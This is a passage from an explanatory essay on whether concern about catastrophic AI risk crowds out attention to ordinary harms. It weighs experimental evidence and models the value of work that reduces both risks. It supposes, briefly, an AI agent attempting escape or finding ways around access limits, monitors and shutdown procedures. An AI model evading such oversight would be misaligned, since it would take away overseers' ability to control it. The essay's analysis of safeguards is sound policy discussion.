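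The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after an adjustment for multiple tests (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance.

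*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes more broadly that claims of distraction are usually false. It also notes that Hoes described existential worries as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so any bias she had probably favored the opposite result. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments are good evidence of what people think just after reading a few headlines, but they don't show what happens after years of news coverage or how a legislature uses its time. They also measured concern, which can rise for one risk without falling for another. Staff time is more limited, since a laboratory with 20 safety researchers can't assign all 20 to two projects at once. At BP, the ordinary risk did crowd out the catastrophic one, as managers watched injury rates while leaks of dangerous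 chemicals increased. It is therefore reasonable to reject the claim that talking about one AI risk makes the public forget the other, while accepting that staff and money can run short.

### Work that reduces both risks

Work that helps with both kinds of failure makes the choice less stark. Suppose a unit of shared work has effectiveness c against ordinary failures and d against catastrophic ones. If the budget is already split in the best way, moving a little of it into shared work reduces the total loss whenever:

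c/a + d/b > 1

Shared work can be the better choice even if it isn't the best option for either problem. If it is 60% as effective as specialized work on each problem, its combined effectiveness is 1.2, compared with 1 for specialized work on a single problem. If it is 90% as effective against ordinary failures but does almost nothing against catastrophic ones, the total is only about 0.9.

Strong candidates include limits on an AI agent's access, monitors that can block an action as it happens, test networks with no route to the internet, and mandatory incident reporting. A company could also practice shutting down an agent completely, and use the same procedure for a runaway billing program or an attempted escape.

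The benefit may be smaller for catastrophes, because a capable agent might find ways around these safeguards. Developers could estimate c by comparing ordinary incidents before and after a change, but they would need red teams to estimate d, because there are no catastrophes to count.

Some work will always serve mainly one aim. A quicker appeals process would have helped Brian Russell when Michigan's software falsely accused him of fraud, and screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop someone from building a pathogen, but neither measure would help with the other problem.
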